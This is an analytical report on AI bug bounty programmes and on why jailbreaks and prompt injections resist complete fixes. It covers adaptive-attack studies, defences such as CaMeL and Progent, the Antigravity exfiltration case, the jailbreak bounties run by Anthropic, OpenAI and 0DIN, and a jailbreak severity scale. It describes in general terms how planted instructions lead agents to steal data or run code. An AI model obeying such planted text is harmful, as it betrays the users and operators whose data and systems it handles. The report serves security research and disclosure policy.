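| Conversation | The visible messages, but not always what the model's tools returned |
| Model version | Often available to developers, but an app may show only a product name |
| Temperature and other settings | Some of them for developers, few or none in an app |
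| System prompt and filters | Only what the company reveals |
| Load on the servers | Nothing |

Bounty rules can make an attack's success rate harder to measure. Microsoft's AI bounty forbade automated testing that "generates significant amounts of traffic". If an attack works 1% of the time, a researcher might need 299 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it work even once, and several times as many to estimate its success rate, which would be slow by hand.

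Even professional testers can record the wrong settings. Anthropic's September card reports that Gray Swan had mislabelled some earlier tests as "without thinking", the setting in which the model answers without first reasoning at length. Reasoning was on because a default in Anthropic's system had changed and the testers had not set the option explicitly.

Companies may also hide changes on purpose. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on the blog thezvi, reports that Anthropic announced safeguards in 2026 that would sometimes alter users' prompts without telling them, to avoid helping people develop advanced AI models. Anthropic withdrew the plan within 48 hours after strong criticism. If the plan had gone ahead, a researcher could have saved a whole conversation and still not known what the model had received.

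The company can often fill these gaps from its own records. Microsoft asked reporters to include a conversation ID, which they could get by typing a short command in the chat. Brown and Jaycox wrote that Google would look for ways to collect the technical details it needs to reproduce reports without compromising users' privacy. Staff could use such records to confirm that an attack had worked once, even if they could not repeat it, as long as the company still had the records when they opened the report.

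## The reason that the flaw cannot be fixed

Staff may reproduce an AI flaw, agree that it is harmful and still refuse to pay because they see nothing they can repair. Piao and colleagues found that OpenAI and Google both give this reason. OpenAI wrote in its 2024 rules that solving model safety issues often takes "substantial research and a broader approach". In Google's case, Brown and Jaycox add that a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks and that staff struggle to tell which are duplicates.

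### One finding, one owner, one change

A bug bounty works best when a report describes one flaw, one team owns the faulty part, and one change removes the problem. In 2024 OpenAI promised credit to the first person to report a unique vulnerability "that leads to a code or configuration change". The SQL injection in the hardware shop's website fits these conditions well, because rewriting the query leaves the rest of the site unchanged.

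SQL injection can be fixed even though an attacker could write endless different commands for a search box, because one change to the query blocks them all. So the number of possible jailbreaks matters less than whether they share a cause that engineers can remove.

To stop a jailbreak, the supplier can retrain the model, add a filter, or do both. Retraining adjusts billions of numbers that together produce everything the model writes. Engineers usually can't find the few that caused one bad answer and change only those. Instead they show the model many attacks and reward it for resisting them. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) notes that collections of attacks are small, so a model quickly learns the patterns in them and remains vulnerable to other kinds of attack. A bounty report adds one more example to the collection. After retraining, engineers also have to check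 that the model hasn't started refusing harmless requests.

A filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that checks what goes into the main model or comes out of it. Engineers can add one much faster than they can retrain the main model, but it misses some attacks and blocks some harmless requests. If a filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless requests on a service that receives a million a day, it rejects 5,000 legitimate requests daily. A stricter setting stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate requests, whereas the corrected database query doesn't block any.

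OpenAI was therefore right that this work differs from fixing ordinary bugs. But it also said that reports sent through its feedback form would help its researchers improve the model, so the reports had some value even without a bug to fix.

### When two jailbreaks are the same

Google pays only the first person to report a flaw, so its staff must decide whether two reports describe the same one. Suppose one researcher gets the shop's assistant to explain how to make the gas by presenting the request as a scene in a novel, and another uses a scene in a play. If staff compare the wording, they count two flaws, and anyone can earn another reward by changing the story. If they compare the technique, both reports use a fictional setting, so only the first earns a reward. If they compare the underlying cause, almost every jailbreak duplicates the first one reported, because they all exploit a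 model's imperfect judgement about what to refuse.

The number of successful attacks on AI models depends on whether rewordings of the same trick are counted separately. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. The organisers removed only exact copies of a text aimed at the same model and scenario, so two rewordings of one trick counted as two successes. When they compared techniques instead, they found some that worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and against several families of models.

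The prize pool was $40,000, or about $4.63 for each successful attack. At $200 each, the lowest reward in OpenAI's 2024 rules, the same attacks would have cost $1.7 million. The participants showed no sign of running out of ideas, since the number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts for every model. Google's worry about an endless supply of attacks is realistic if it has to pay for each wording.

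Paying for each new technique would cost much less, although staff and researchers would argue about what counts as new. Google said in 2024 that it planned to give grants to selected researchers to study jailbreaks, partly to find objective ways to identify duplicates. Some companies limit the problem by paying only for universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many harmful requests.

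### Google's known issues in Antigravity

Bounty programmes don't usually pay for flaws that the company has already found. Google's 2023 criteria applied this rule to AI: "issues that we already know about are not eligible for reward". The rule is fair when a specific bug is waiting to be fixed, because another report of it adds nothing. But if a company lists a whole type of attack as known, it can also exclude attacks of that type that nobody has found yet.

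In November 2025 Google released Antigravity, a coding tool whose agent can read files, run commands and browse the web. Within days, researchers showed that hidden instructions could make it steal data or run an attacker's code. Willison (2025) notes in *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* that Google was working on fixes for both problems but listed them as known issues, so they did not qualify for a reward. He also quotes another researcher, who said Google had called a report of data theft "intended behavior". The two answers are hard to defend together, because a company has no reason to fix behavior it intended.

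Some of Antigravity's flaws were older than the product. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* explains that Google had licensed Windsurf's code for about $2.4 billion, and that Johann Rehberger had reported several of the same weaknesses to Windsurf in May 2025. By default, Antigravity let the model decide whether a command was safe to run. It also didn't ask the user before calling a tool connected through MCP or fetching a web address that could carry stolen data to an attacker. Rehberger considers the repairs "relatively simple bug fixes".

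The attack that Willison describes depended on an equally specific mistake. Antigravity's browser could visit only approved sites, but the default list included a service that lets anyone record incoming requests. Google could delete that entry without making the model any better at recognising hidden instructions. Extra approval steps would slow developers down, and people may click through them without reading. Still, a report of a missing approval step or a bad list entry can lead to the kind of code or configuration change that bounties are meant to pay for.

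Google seems to accept some reports on these grounds. *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)* (2026), a researcher's account of a flaw in another Google coding tool, quotes Google's list of known issues in Antigravity, in which Google asks people to report cases where the agent runs commands after the user has switched off automatic execution. CyberScoop reports a similar case, in which the security company Pillar Security used prompt injection to run code even in Antigravity's Secure Mode, because one type of call never reached the security check. Pillar reported the flaw on 6 January 2026. Google patched it 53 days later and paid a bounty, although it had not solved prompt injection in general.

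### Why a model confuses instructions with data

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published the best-known argument that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, warns security staff against treating the two attacks alike.

Both attacks get a system to treat someone's data as an instruction. With SQL, programmers can prevent this by using a parameterised query, which sends the visitor's text separately from the command. The separation holds whatever the visitor types.

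A language model has no enforced separation between instructions and data. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model whether a CV meets the job's requirements, when the candidate has hidden a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it. The model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. Developers can put markers around the CV and train the model to ignore instructions inside them, but the model learns only a tendency to do so, because nothing in its design forces it to follow the markers.

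David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who has fewer. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that they can only make a language model's confusion less likely and less damaging, and that organisations unable to accept the remaining risk may need to use something else.

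Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn part of this argument into a proof. They consider a judge that sees only the model's internal representation of a piece of text, meaning the numbers into which the model converts it, and has to guess whether the text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest error rate that any judge can achieve is:

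Error = ½ × (1 − TV)

TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the two sets of representations are. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. With a TV of 0.98, even the best possible judge is wrong 1% of the time. That might be tolerable if the errors fell at random, but an attacker can search for text in the overlap.

The overlap is certain for individual words, because a word such as "send" has the same starting representation in a user's request and in a stranger's email. Pant and colleagues assume, but don't prove, that representations also overlap deeper in the model, where they depend on the surrounding text too. Their result means that security can't be guaranteed in systems where the model itself makes the security decisions, but it doesn't measure how often attacks will succeed. It doesn't apply if separate software decides which tools the model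 may use, or if the system processes trusted and untrusted text separately and tightly controls how they interact.

Jailbreaks have a different cause. The user is allowed to give the model instructions, so perfectly separating instructions from data would not stop someone from asking for a dangerous recipe. The model or a filter has to judge the request itself. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) finds that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, filters for prompts and answers face significant computational barriers. As with prompt injection, this theoretical limit is a reason not to promise perfect protection, but it does not show how well a particular filter works.

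### How well the defences hold

The strongest evidence that researchers had overestimated their defences came in October 2025, when *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original studies had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had typically used a fixed set of known attacks or general methods not adapted to the defence.

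Nasr and colleagues, who included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested defences against attackers that could adapt. An automated attacker proposes prompts, scores how close each comes to working, keeps the most promising and uses them to write the next set. The researchers tried three automated methods of this general kind and also ran a competition with more than 500 people. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. The table gives examples from the four types of defence they tested.

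| Type of defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Marks the trusted text, or repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Training (MetaSecAlign) | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Filtering | Uses a second model to detect attacks | 71% against one filter, over 90% against three others |
| Hidden check (MELON) | Runs the model again with a different request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

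Static attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the prompting defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign. People did even better than the automated attackers. Together, the competitors succeeded in all of the selected scenarios, while an automated search succeeded in 69%.

These figures don't predict how often an ordinary criminal will succeed. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take, so they gave the attackers plenty of computing power and, in the filter tests, let them see how confident the filter was. They still consider filters useful against less skilled attackers.

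*AutoDojo* (2026) confirms that fixed tests are misleading. It tested PIGuard, the filter that had performed best against the attacks by Nasr and colleagues. On one model, PIGuard blocked every fixed attack but let through 28% of the adapted ones, even though the attacker had only a small budget.

However, models have become much more resistant. To train GPT-5.6, OpenAI built an automated attacker called GPT-Red, which Wallace and colleagues describe as the product of the largest documented safety training run for a language model. GPT-Red attacks a group of defending models and earns a reward when an attack works, while the defenders earn rewards for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. Both sides improve together, so the defenders keep meeting new attacks and can't just memorise old ones. This addresses the weakness of small collections. OpenAI calls GPT-5.6 its most robust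 model so far, but Wallace and colleagues write that "robustness remains far from solved".

Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in November 2026. By then, attacks from the public competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, asked whether this meant prompt injection was solved. They gave 16 AI agents, in eight teams, up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. The agents shared notes and could see each other's best attacks. They had to make the target model call a tool unrelated to the user's request, such as recording someone's blood pressure during a task about booking a tutor.

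| Model under attack | Scenarios resisted after 150 attempts | Scenarios resisted after all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

The large differences between the models suggest that companies can do something about prompt injection. These differences may come partly from size and general ability, since Argon is more capable than the Flash versions. But Argon still failed in about a third of the scenarios, and its resistance depended on which model ran the attack. It withstood 150 attempts in every scenario when older Gemini models ran the attack, and in 87% of scenarios when Argon itself did. A defence that passes today's tests may therefore fail when attackers get a better model.

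Kurakin and colleagues made the test harder for the models by switching off Google's defences outside the model. They also chose harmless actions as the attacker's goal, so a model couldn't block an attack by recognising that the action was dangerous. In a separate test of Gemini 3.6 Flash with those defences on, a weaker attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts. That is a much better result for the defender, but the separate test used different scenarios and allowed far fewer attempts.

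### Limits on what the agent can do

Since nobody can promise that a model will ignore every hidden instruction, David C recommends limiting what happens when it obeys one. The most useful limits come from ordinary software, which applies the same rule every time. Under one simple principle, a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. An email assistant reading a stranger's message would lose its ability to forward the user's mail, since the stranger has no right to forward it.

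*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reviews several systems that work this way. Progent checks each tool call against rules about what the agent may do. Its developers reported that it cut the success rate of attacks on a standard test from 39.9% to 1.0%. CaMeL tracks where each piece of information came from and who may receive it. If an address came from a stranger's email, CaMeL can refuse to send private files there, however convincing the email was. In its developers' tests, it stopped every attack of the kind it was designed to stop.

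These protections make an agent less useful or more expensive. CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, and used almost three times as many tokens. A strict rule could also block actions that users want. For example, someone who asks an assistant to pay an invoice in an email wants it to act on information from an outsider.

Narisetty and colleagues also warn that the published results come mostly from fixed attacks, the same kind of test that had made earlier defences look strong. They therefore tested Progent with an attack adapted to it. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adapted attack did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. The result is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because they used one small model and one handwritten type of attack. The rules can also fail if the system trusts the wrong source,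 for example when a user pastes in a stranger's text and the software treats it as the user's own.

Limiting an assistant's tools does little against jailbreaks. When the shop's assistant explains how to make a poisonous gas, the text itself is dangerous, and the assistant needs no tool to produce it. The shop can reduce the risk with filters, training and monitoring, but it can't put a simple permission check between the answer and the harm. The claim that a flaw cannot be fixed is therefore much stronger for jailbreaks than for prompt injections that make an agent act.

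### Spectre and other flaws without a complete fix

A company can treat a flaw as a vulnerability even if the flaw has no complete fix. ISO/IEC 29147's definition of a vulnerability doesn't depend on whether the maker knows how to repair it. Like CISA, the standard counts a change that only reduces a vulnerability as remediation. The company can also warn users while it works on a better fix.

The Spectre flaws, which became public in January 2018, are an example. To save time, a modern processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and starts running them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, a small, fast memory. An attacker can cause a wrong prediction while the processor handles secret data, then work out the secret by timing how quickly the processor reads certain parts of memory.

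Guessing ahead makes processors much faster, so manufacturers couldn't just remove it, and no software update could redesign the chips people already owned. Companies changed operating systems, browsers and the processors' built-in software to make Spectre attacks harder. Some of these changes slowed computers down, and researchers kept finding new variants for years. But Spectre received CVEs from the start, and nobody argued that the lack of a complete fix put it outside security.

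Microsoft even offered special bounties for this type of flaw from March to the end of December 2018. It paid up to $250,000 for a new category of attack, up to $200,000 for a way around the protections in Windows or its Azure cloud service, and up to $25,000 for an example of a known flaw in Windows 10 or its Edge browser. Microsoft also had the problem Google describes with variants, and dealt with it by paying much less for them than for a new category. It treated a way around a partial defence as a valuable finding too.

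Spectre shows that a company can run a bounty for flaws it cannot fully fix, but not that it should pay similar amounts for jailbreaks. Spectre broke a clear boundary by letting one program read another's secrets, while a jailbreak often affects only its author's session. Microsoft also had little reason to fear thousands of valid reports, because finding a new category of processor attack takes rare skills and a lot of work, whereas many people can write a jailbreak.

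OpenAI's own rules weaken the argument further. Narisetty and colleagues quote the company as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", yet its Safety Bug Bounty covers prompt injections that reliably hijack a user's agent. OpenAI is therefore willing to pay for reports of a flaw it doesn't expect to fix completely when the attack has an obvious victim.

### What another variant is worth

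The best defence of the exclusion is that a company that pays for every variant of an attack spends money and staff time on examples that may teach it very little. This argument has become stronger as automated attackers have improved. In scenarios from the public competition, GPT-Red found more successful attacks than human participants had. OpenAI can now produce large numbers of attacks itself and use them in training, so it gains little from buying another reworded prompt. If it did pay for them, outsiders could use AI to generate variants too.

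Some reports are still worth much more than another training example. A researcher may find a technique that the automated attacker has missed, or show that an agent can send information out without approval. Brown and Jaycox acknowledge that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects", which is another reason to want reports of new ones. A company can avoid paying for endless variants by publishing the techniques it already knows, capping the total reward for each, and paying for findings that change its defences.

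OpenAI has moved partly in this direction. Its 2026 safety bounty may accept flaws outside the listed categories if they offer a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". That is a better test than asking whether anyone can eliminate a whole type of attack. The missing approvals in Antigravity would probably have met the second condition. A dangerous jailbreak technique that nobody at the company had seen before might not, because the right response could be months of training.

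## Programmes that pay for jailbreaks and other excluded findings

Anthropic has a separate programme, with very narrow rules, that pays up to $35,000 for a dangerous jailbreak technique it hasn't seen before, even if the right response takes months of work. Its ordinary security bounty excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, as most other companies' bounties do. OpenAI divides its bounties in a similar way. 0DIN, which belongs to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, pays for flaws in other companies' models.

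### Anthropic's list of forbidden questions

Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced the first of these schemes in August 2024. Invited researchers tested unreleased safeguards and could earn up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak in a high-risk area, such as cybersecurity or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. To make "universal" testable, Anthropic chose specific harmful questions and counted a jailbreak as universal if it got the model to answer a set number of them.

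In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) raised the top reward to $25,000 and limited the scheme to CBRN weapons. Participants attacked a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet protected by Constitutional Classifiers, filters based on a written list of principles about what content to allow. The round ended on 18 May, and four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a new round on Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes the current scheme, which has no end date, covers only biological threats and pays up to $35,000. Researchers apply through HackerOne, and those accepted receive the questions and free access to Anthropic's most advanced model with its current filters. Anthropic pays on a sliding scale, based on how detailed and accurate the answers are.

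A good reason to pay only for universal jailbreaks is that someone who wants to make a weapon has to solve many problems in a row, so a trick that works on one question is of limited use to them. The rule also filters out lucky results. If a technique gets a full answer to each question 80% of the time, and the results are independent, it will get full answers to all of five questions 33% of the time and all of ten questions 11% of the time. Researchers can try again, but a longer list still makes the test much stricter.

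A fixed list of questions deals with most of the objections that other companies raise. Anthropic can't dismiss an answer as expected behaviour when it has listed the question as one the model must not answer. Researchers don't have to prove that anyone would be harmed, because Anthropic chose the questions for their danger, and experts can judge an answer without making anything in a laboratory. Staff can reproduce a result by putting the same questions to the same model, which avoids many of the mismatches in ordinary triage. The technique has to be new, so rewording an old one earns nothing, although Anthropic alone decides what is new.

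The programme doesn't depend on a permanent fix either. Its stated aims include continuing to measure how well the safeguards work and finding out whether Anthropic's monitoring detects the attacks. A successful jailbreak helps with both, even before anyone knows how to stop it.

### What the participants found

Anthropic reported the results of two large tests of Constitutional Classifiers in early 2025.

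| | Private test, 2024 | Public test, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Active participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours of work | over 3,000 | about 3,700 |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

In the public test, four people got past all eight questions, but only one clearly did so with a single technique. Nearly all participants received nothing. Anthropic paid the winners $55,000 in total, or about $15 for each hour that all participants spent on the test.

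The two results aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic made the filters much less strict before the public test. In the private test they also refused many harmless questions, which made the system easier to defend but annoying to use. The private test's result of zero is still impressive, but 3,000 hours is only about 18 months of full-time work for one person, and a government or a large criminal group could put in far more hours.

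Other models have done worse. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report that research by one of them used combinations of simple, public techniques to find tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. They also mention a universal jailbreak that made OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks. Rich Barton-Cooper works at MATS, a research training programme, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers.

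### OpenAI's public and private bounties

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty of March 2026 is open to the public. Besides prompt injections that meet its 50% threshold, OpenAI accepts reports of:

- an agent that performs forbidden actions on OpenAI's own website at scale
- other agent behaviour that could plausibly cause material harm
- model answers that reveal company secrets, including secrets about how its models reason
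- ways around its controls on automated use, or around account suspensions and bans

OpenAI's safety and security teams both review reports and can pass them to each other, so a report sent to the wrong programme shouldn't be lost. Jailbreaks remain out of scope, and two of the three main headings in the rules concern harm to OpenAI rather than to its users.

OpenAI pays for jailbreaks only in private campaigns on particular harms. It has run campaigns on biological risks for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and later for GPT-5.5. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an undated forum post, reports that the GPT-5.5 campaign offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that gets past all five of OpenAI's biology questions. The offer lasted about three months and covered the model only in the desktop version of Codex. Applicants needed relevant experience and had to sign a non-disclosure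 agreement. Anthropic uses nearly the same method.

The public programme seems to have paid very little. According to the post, OpenAI had rewarded six reports, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The post dates the programme to July 2025, eight months before OpenAI announced it, so it isn't clear what period the six rewards cover. Its author thinks the most likely explanation for the low payments is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but the strict 50% threshold could explain them just as well.

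### What 0DIN pays for

0DIN offers rewards for most kinds of AI flaw. The table lists its rewards for flaws in models, taken from its *Program Scope*, and for flaws in AI applications such as Cursor and Microsoft's Copilot.

| Finding | Reward |
|---|---|
| Learning a model's parameters or architecture | $15,000 |
| Making an application run commands | $5,000–$15,000 |
| Making an application change or delete data | $2,500–$7,500 |
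| Putting harmful or misleading material into a model's data or output | $5,000 |
| Making an application disclose data | $1,000–$5,000 |
| Escaping the sandbox where a model runs code | $2,500 |
| Jailbreaking a model | $500–$1,000 |
| Extracting a system prompt | $100 |

0DIN ranks these flaws much as the AI companies do, with thefts and unauthorised actions at the top and forbidden text near the bottom. It may not actually pay the $100 for a system prompt, because it marks prompt extraction "N/A" for every model on its list. It also refuses jailbreaks about illicit substances for all the Claude models it covers and for several others, and jailbreaks about copyright for some models from Amazon, IBM, Nvidia and xAI. It probably refuses these jailbreaks because they are too common to be worth buying.

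The list of applications includes Google's Antigravity, so a researcher might still be able to sell 0DIN a finding that Google dismisses as a known issue.

0DIN can't repair any of these models, so the lack of a fix gives it no reason to refuse a report. It is more interested in how widely a technique works. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* sets out a formula for this:

JEF score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.30 × RT + 0.30 × FD)

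BV is the share of vendors whose models the technique defeats, and BM is the share of models it defeats. RT is the share of test subjects the technique can be adapted to, and FD is the average quality of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a technique that works on three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with an average quality of 80%, scores 6.95 out of 10.

The formula doesn't account for how dangerous the answers are. A technique that produced perfect answers about one subject from one of the ten models would score only 3.65, even if the subject were nerve gas. The score is useful for comparing techniques, but it would be a poor guide to which reports a company should review first.

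Of the three buyers, only 0DIN might pay for the jailbreak of the hardware shop's assistant. Anthropic's paid programme covers biology, as OpenAI's known private campaigns did, but a recipe for poisonous gas is chemistry. If the same prompt worked on a model that 0DIN lists, the researcher might earn $500.

### The severity scale that followed the Fable 5 dispute

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon got past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote an exploit, code that uses a vulnerability to attack a system. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) plays down the finding, reporting that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, makes it sound more serious, saying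 that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks. The US government restricted access to the model in response.

The two sides had no common way to describe how bad the jailbreak was. Anthropic had begun to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and in July Anthropic published an early version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Staff score a jailbreak on four measures:

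- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- **Breadth:** how many kinds of target or attack the same technique works for
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique

A jailbreak with no capability gain is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores would be. For all others, staff add the four scores to get a minimum level. They can then raise the level but not lower it. For example, they can raise it if a single output is dangerous in itself, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software, or if the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with other open findings.

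Staff may also raise the level if a jailbreak exploits a weakness so basic that it will take a long time to fix. OpenAI and Google have given the same difficulty as a reason not to pay for such reports. The scale also has a more sensible rule for unreliable results, since a technique that needs many retries gets a lower score for ease but is not excluded.

Anthropic also wrote down what the filters should block. Its list classes ransomware as prohibited and exploit writing as high-risk, and it includes low-risk and harmless tasks. Anthropic deliberately blocks some of the low-risk and harmless tasks so that fewer dangerous requests slip through. It calls this a safety margin and treats a jailbreak that unlocks only those tasks as minor. Researchers can use the list to check whether the model should have refused a request, which is impossible with most chatbots. However, the high-risk category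 includes work on bug bounties, so people who report flaws can't get Fable 5's help with it until Anthropic has a better way to check who is asking.

The Amazon case also weakens the claim that companies can do little about a single jailbreak. Within about two weeks, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, although it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after engineers have seen only a few examples.

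### Scoring an invented jailbreak

Suppose a researcher finds a way to phrase requests so that Fable 5 writes exploits for known flaws in online-shop software.

| Measure | What the researcher found | Likely score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No other widely available model can do this, and it saves an expert several days. But a third of the exploits fail, and only an expert can tell which. | Fairly high |
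| Breadth | It works for two common types of web flaw and for no other kind of attack. | Low to middling |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works about once in four tries, after careful prompting. | Middling |
| Discoverability | The researcher, whom Anthropic trusts, has told nobody else. | Zero |

The total would probably put this jailbreak somewhere in the middle of the scale. If somebody then posted the technique online, its discoverability score would rise from zero to the maximum, which could move it up a level even though the technique had not changed. This is sensible for deciding how fast to respond, but it would be a bad way to set rewards, because the same jailbreak could be rated more severe if the researcher published it than if they kept it private.

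If another company releases a free model that writes the same exploits for anyone who asks, the capability gain falls to zero and the jailbreak becomes CJS-0, even if the technique still works and is widely available online. Anthropic illustrates this with the Log4j vulnerability. A jailbroken model that could find it would have been serious in December 2021, when by assumption no other tool could, but would add nothing today because every scanner detects it.

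Used this way, the scale measures the extra risk one model creates rather than the total risk, so one careless company can lower the severity ratings of everybody else's jailbreaks by releasing a model with weak safeguards. The scale also favours Anthropic's side of the June dispute. The Amazon technique would presumably have scored zero or close to it on capability gain, since other models could do the same things. That doesn't make the measure wrong, but it is a reason for someone other than Anthropic to do the scoring when a government is involved.

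### How others responded

Anthropic opened a HackerOne channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 along with the scale. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the channel as unpaid but unusually open. Anyone can submit a report without signing an NDA, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and tell other companies whose models have the same problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale and want other developers to adopt it and extend it to other grave harms.

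Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a newsletter article by a security practitioner, calls the four measures a solid foundation but objects that they don't account for where the model is deployed. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. CVSS base scores have the same weakness, and the article predicts that most organisations will not adjust jailbreak scores to their own situation, just as they didn't with CVSS. Anthropic can answer that it scores the model and can't know every product that someone builds on it, but then the companies that build those products need a second score.

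Resilient Cyber also doubts that the companies whose models are being judged should own the scale, and would prefer that a body such as OWASP own it. OWASP has its own draft, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, which covers other AI flaws as well as jailbreaks. The article's author, a founding member of that project, admits to being biased. So far, however, the industry has developed its own scale. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, proposed a rating based on capability gains, scope and ease of use, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026). A shared scale is better than a separate one at each company, but the forum's members still sell the models being judged.

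### Where fixed questions stop working

Anthropic and OpenAI can run these programmes because they chose subjects where they know in advance what a model must never explain. Specialists mostly agree on whether an answer about a pathogen is correct and detailed. A company can then write the questions once and use them for every report.

Many harmful outputs don't fit this pattern. Bias may show only across many answers. A health chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose is answering an ordinary question, which nobody could put on a list of forbidden ones. A reply that is fine for most people may harm someone who is desperate. A company could still collect and study reports of such failures, but it couldn't judge each one by running a technique against ten questions.

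Each new subject also adds to the cost, because it needs its own questions, grading rules and experts who can apply them. 0DIN accepts jailbreaks on a wider range of subjects, but pays at most $1,000 for each. A company may reasonably decide that it can afford to assess jailbreaks about biological weapons but not ones that produce insults. However, two of its largest competitors already assess jailbreak reports, so it can no longer say that nobody can.

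### Secrecy, short windows and the choice of harms

Critics mostly object to the terms of these programmes. Participants in Anthropic's programme may say that it exists and that they take part, but they need permission to disclose any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote similar terms from OpenAI, whose NDA covers all prompts, findings and communications. They point out that a participant whose jailbreak also works on a competitor's model may not be allowed to warn that competitor.

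Some secrecy is necessary, because the list of questions would be useful to anyone who wanted the answers, and a working jailbreak is dangerous until the company has blocked it. But that doesn't justify permanent silence about a technique that no longer works. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower NDA that would protect only the full prompts and the harmful answers. Researchers could describe their work in general terms once the flaw was fixed or a set period had passed, and could inform governments and other affected developers at any time. This would keep nearly all of the protection and let outsiders check how often the safeguards fail.

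Participants also have to trust the company's grading. Anthropic grades reports with an internal rubric and decides at its own discretion which ones deserve a reward, but it has an interest in saying that nobody found a universal jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish their rubrics and let an independent expert hear appeals. Of these two changes, only publishing the rubrics might help attackers, and only a little.

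The complaint about short windows now applies more to OpenAI than to Anthropic. A three-month campaign on one product misses jailbreaks found after it ends, and models change all year. Anthropic's biology programme runs continuously, but people still have to apply, and Anthropic prefers applicants with a track record in this kind of work. The forum post suggests a test environment where newcomers could demonstrate their skills, perhaps graded by a language model.

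Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that a researcher outside these programmes has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak for CBRN weapons. This slightly overstates the problem at Anthropic, whose security bounty rules give an email address for jailbreaks. But in December 2026, the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr reported one researcher's complaint that Anthropic doesn't answer emails about a jailbreak that still works (*Anthropic*, 2026).

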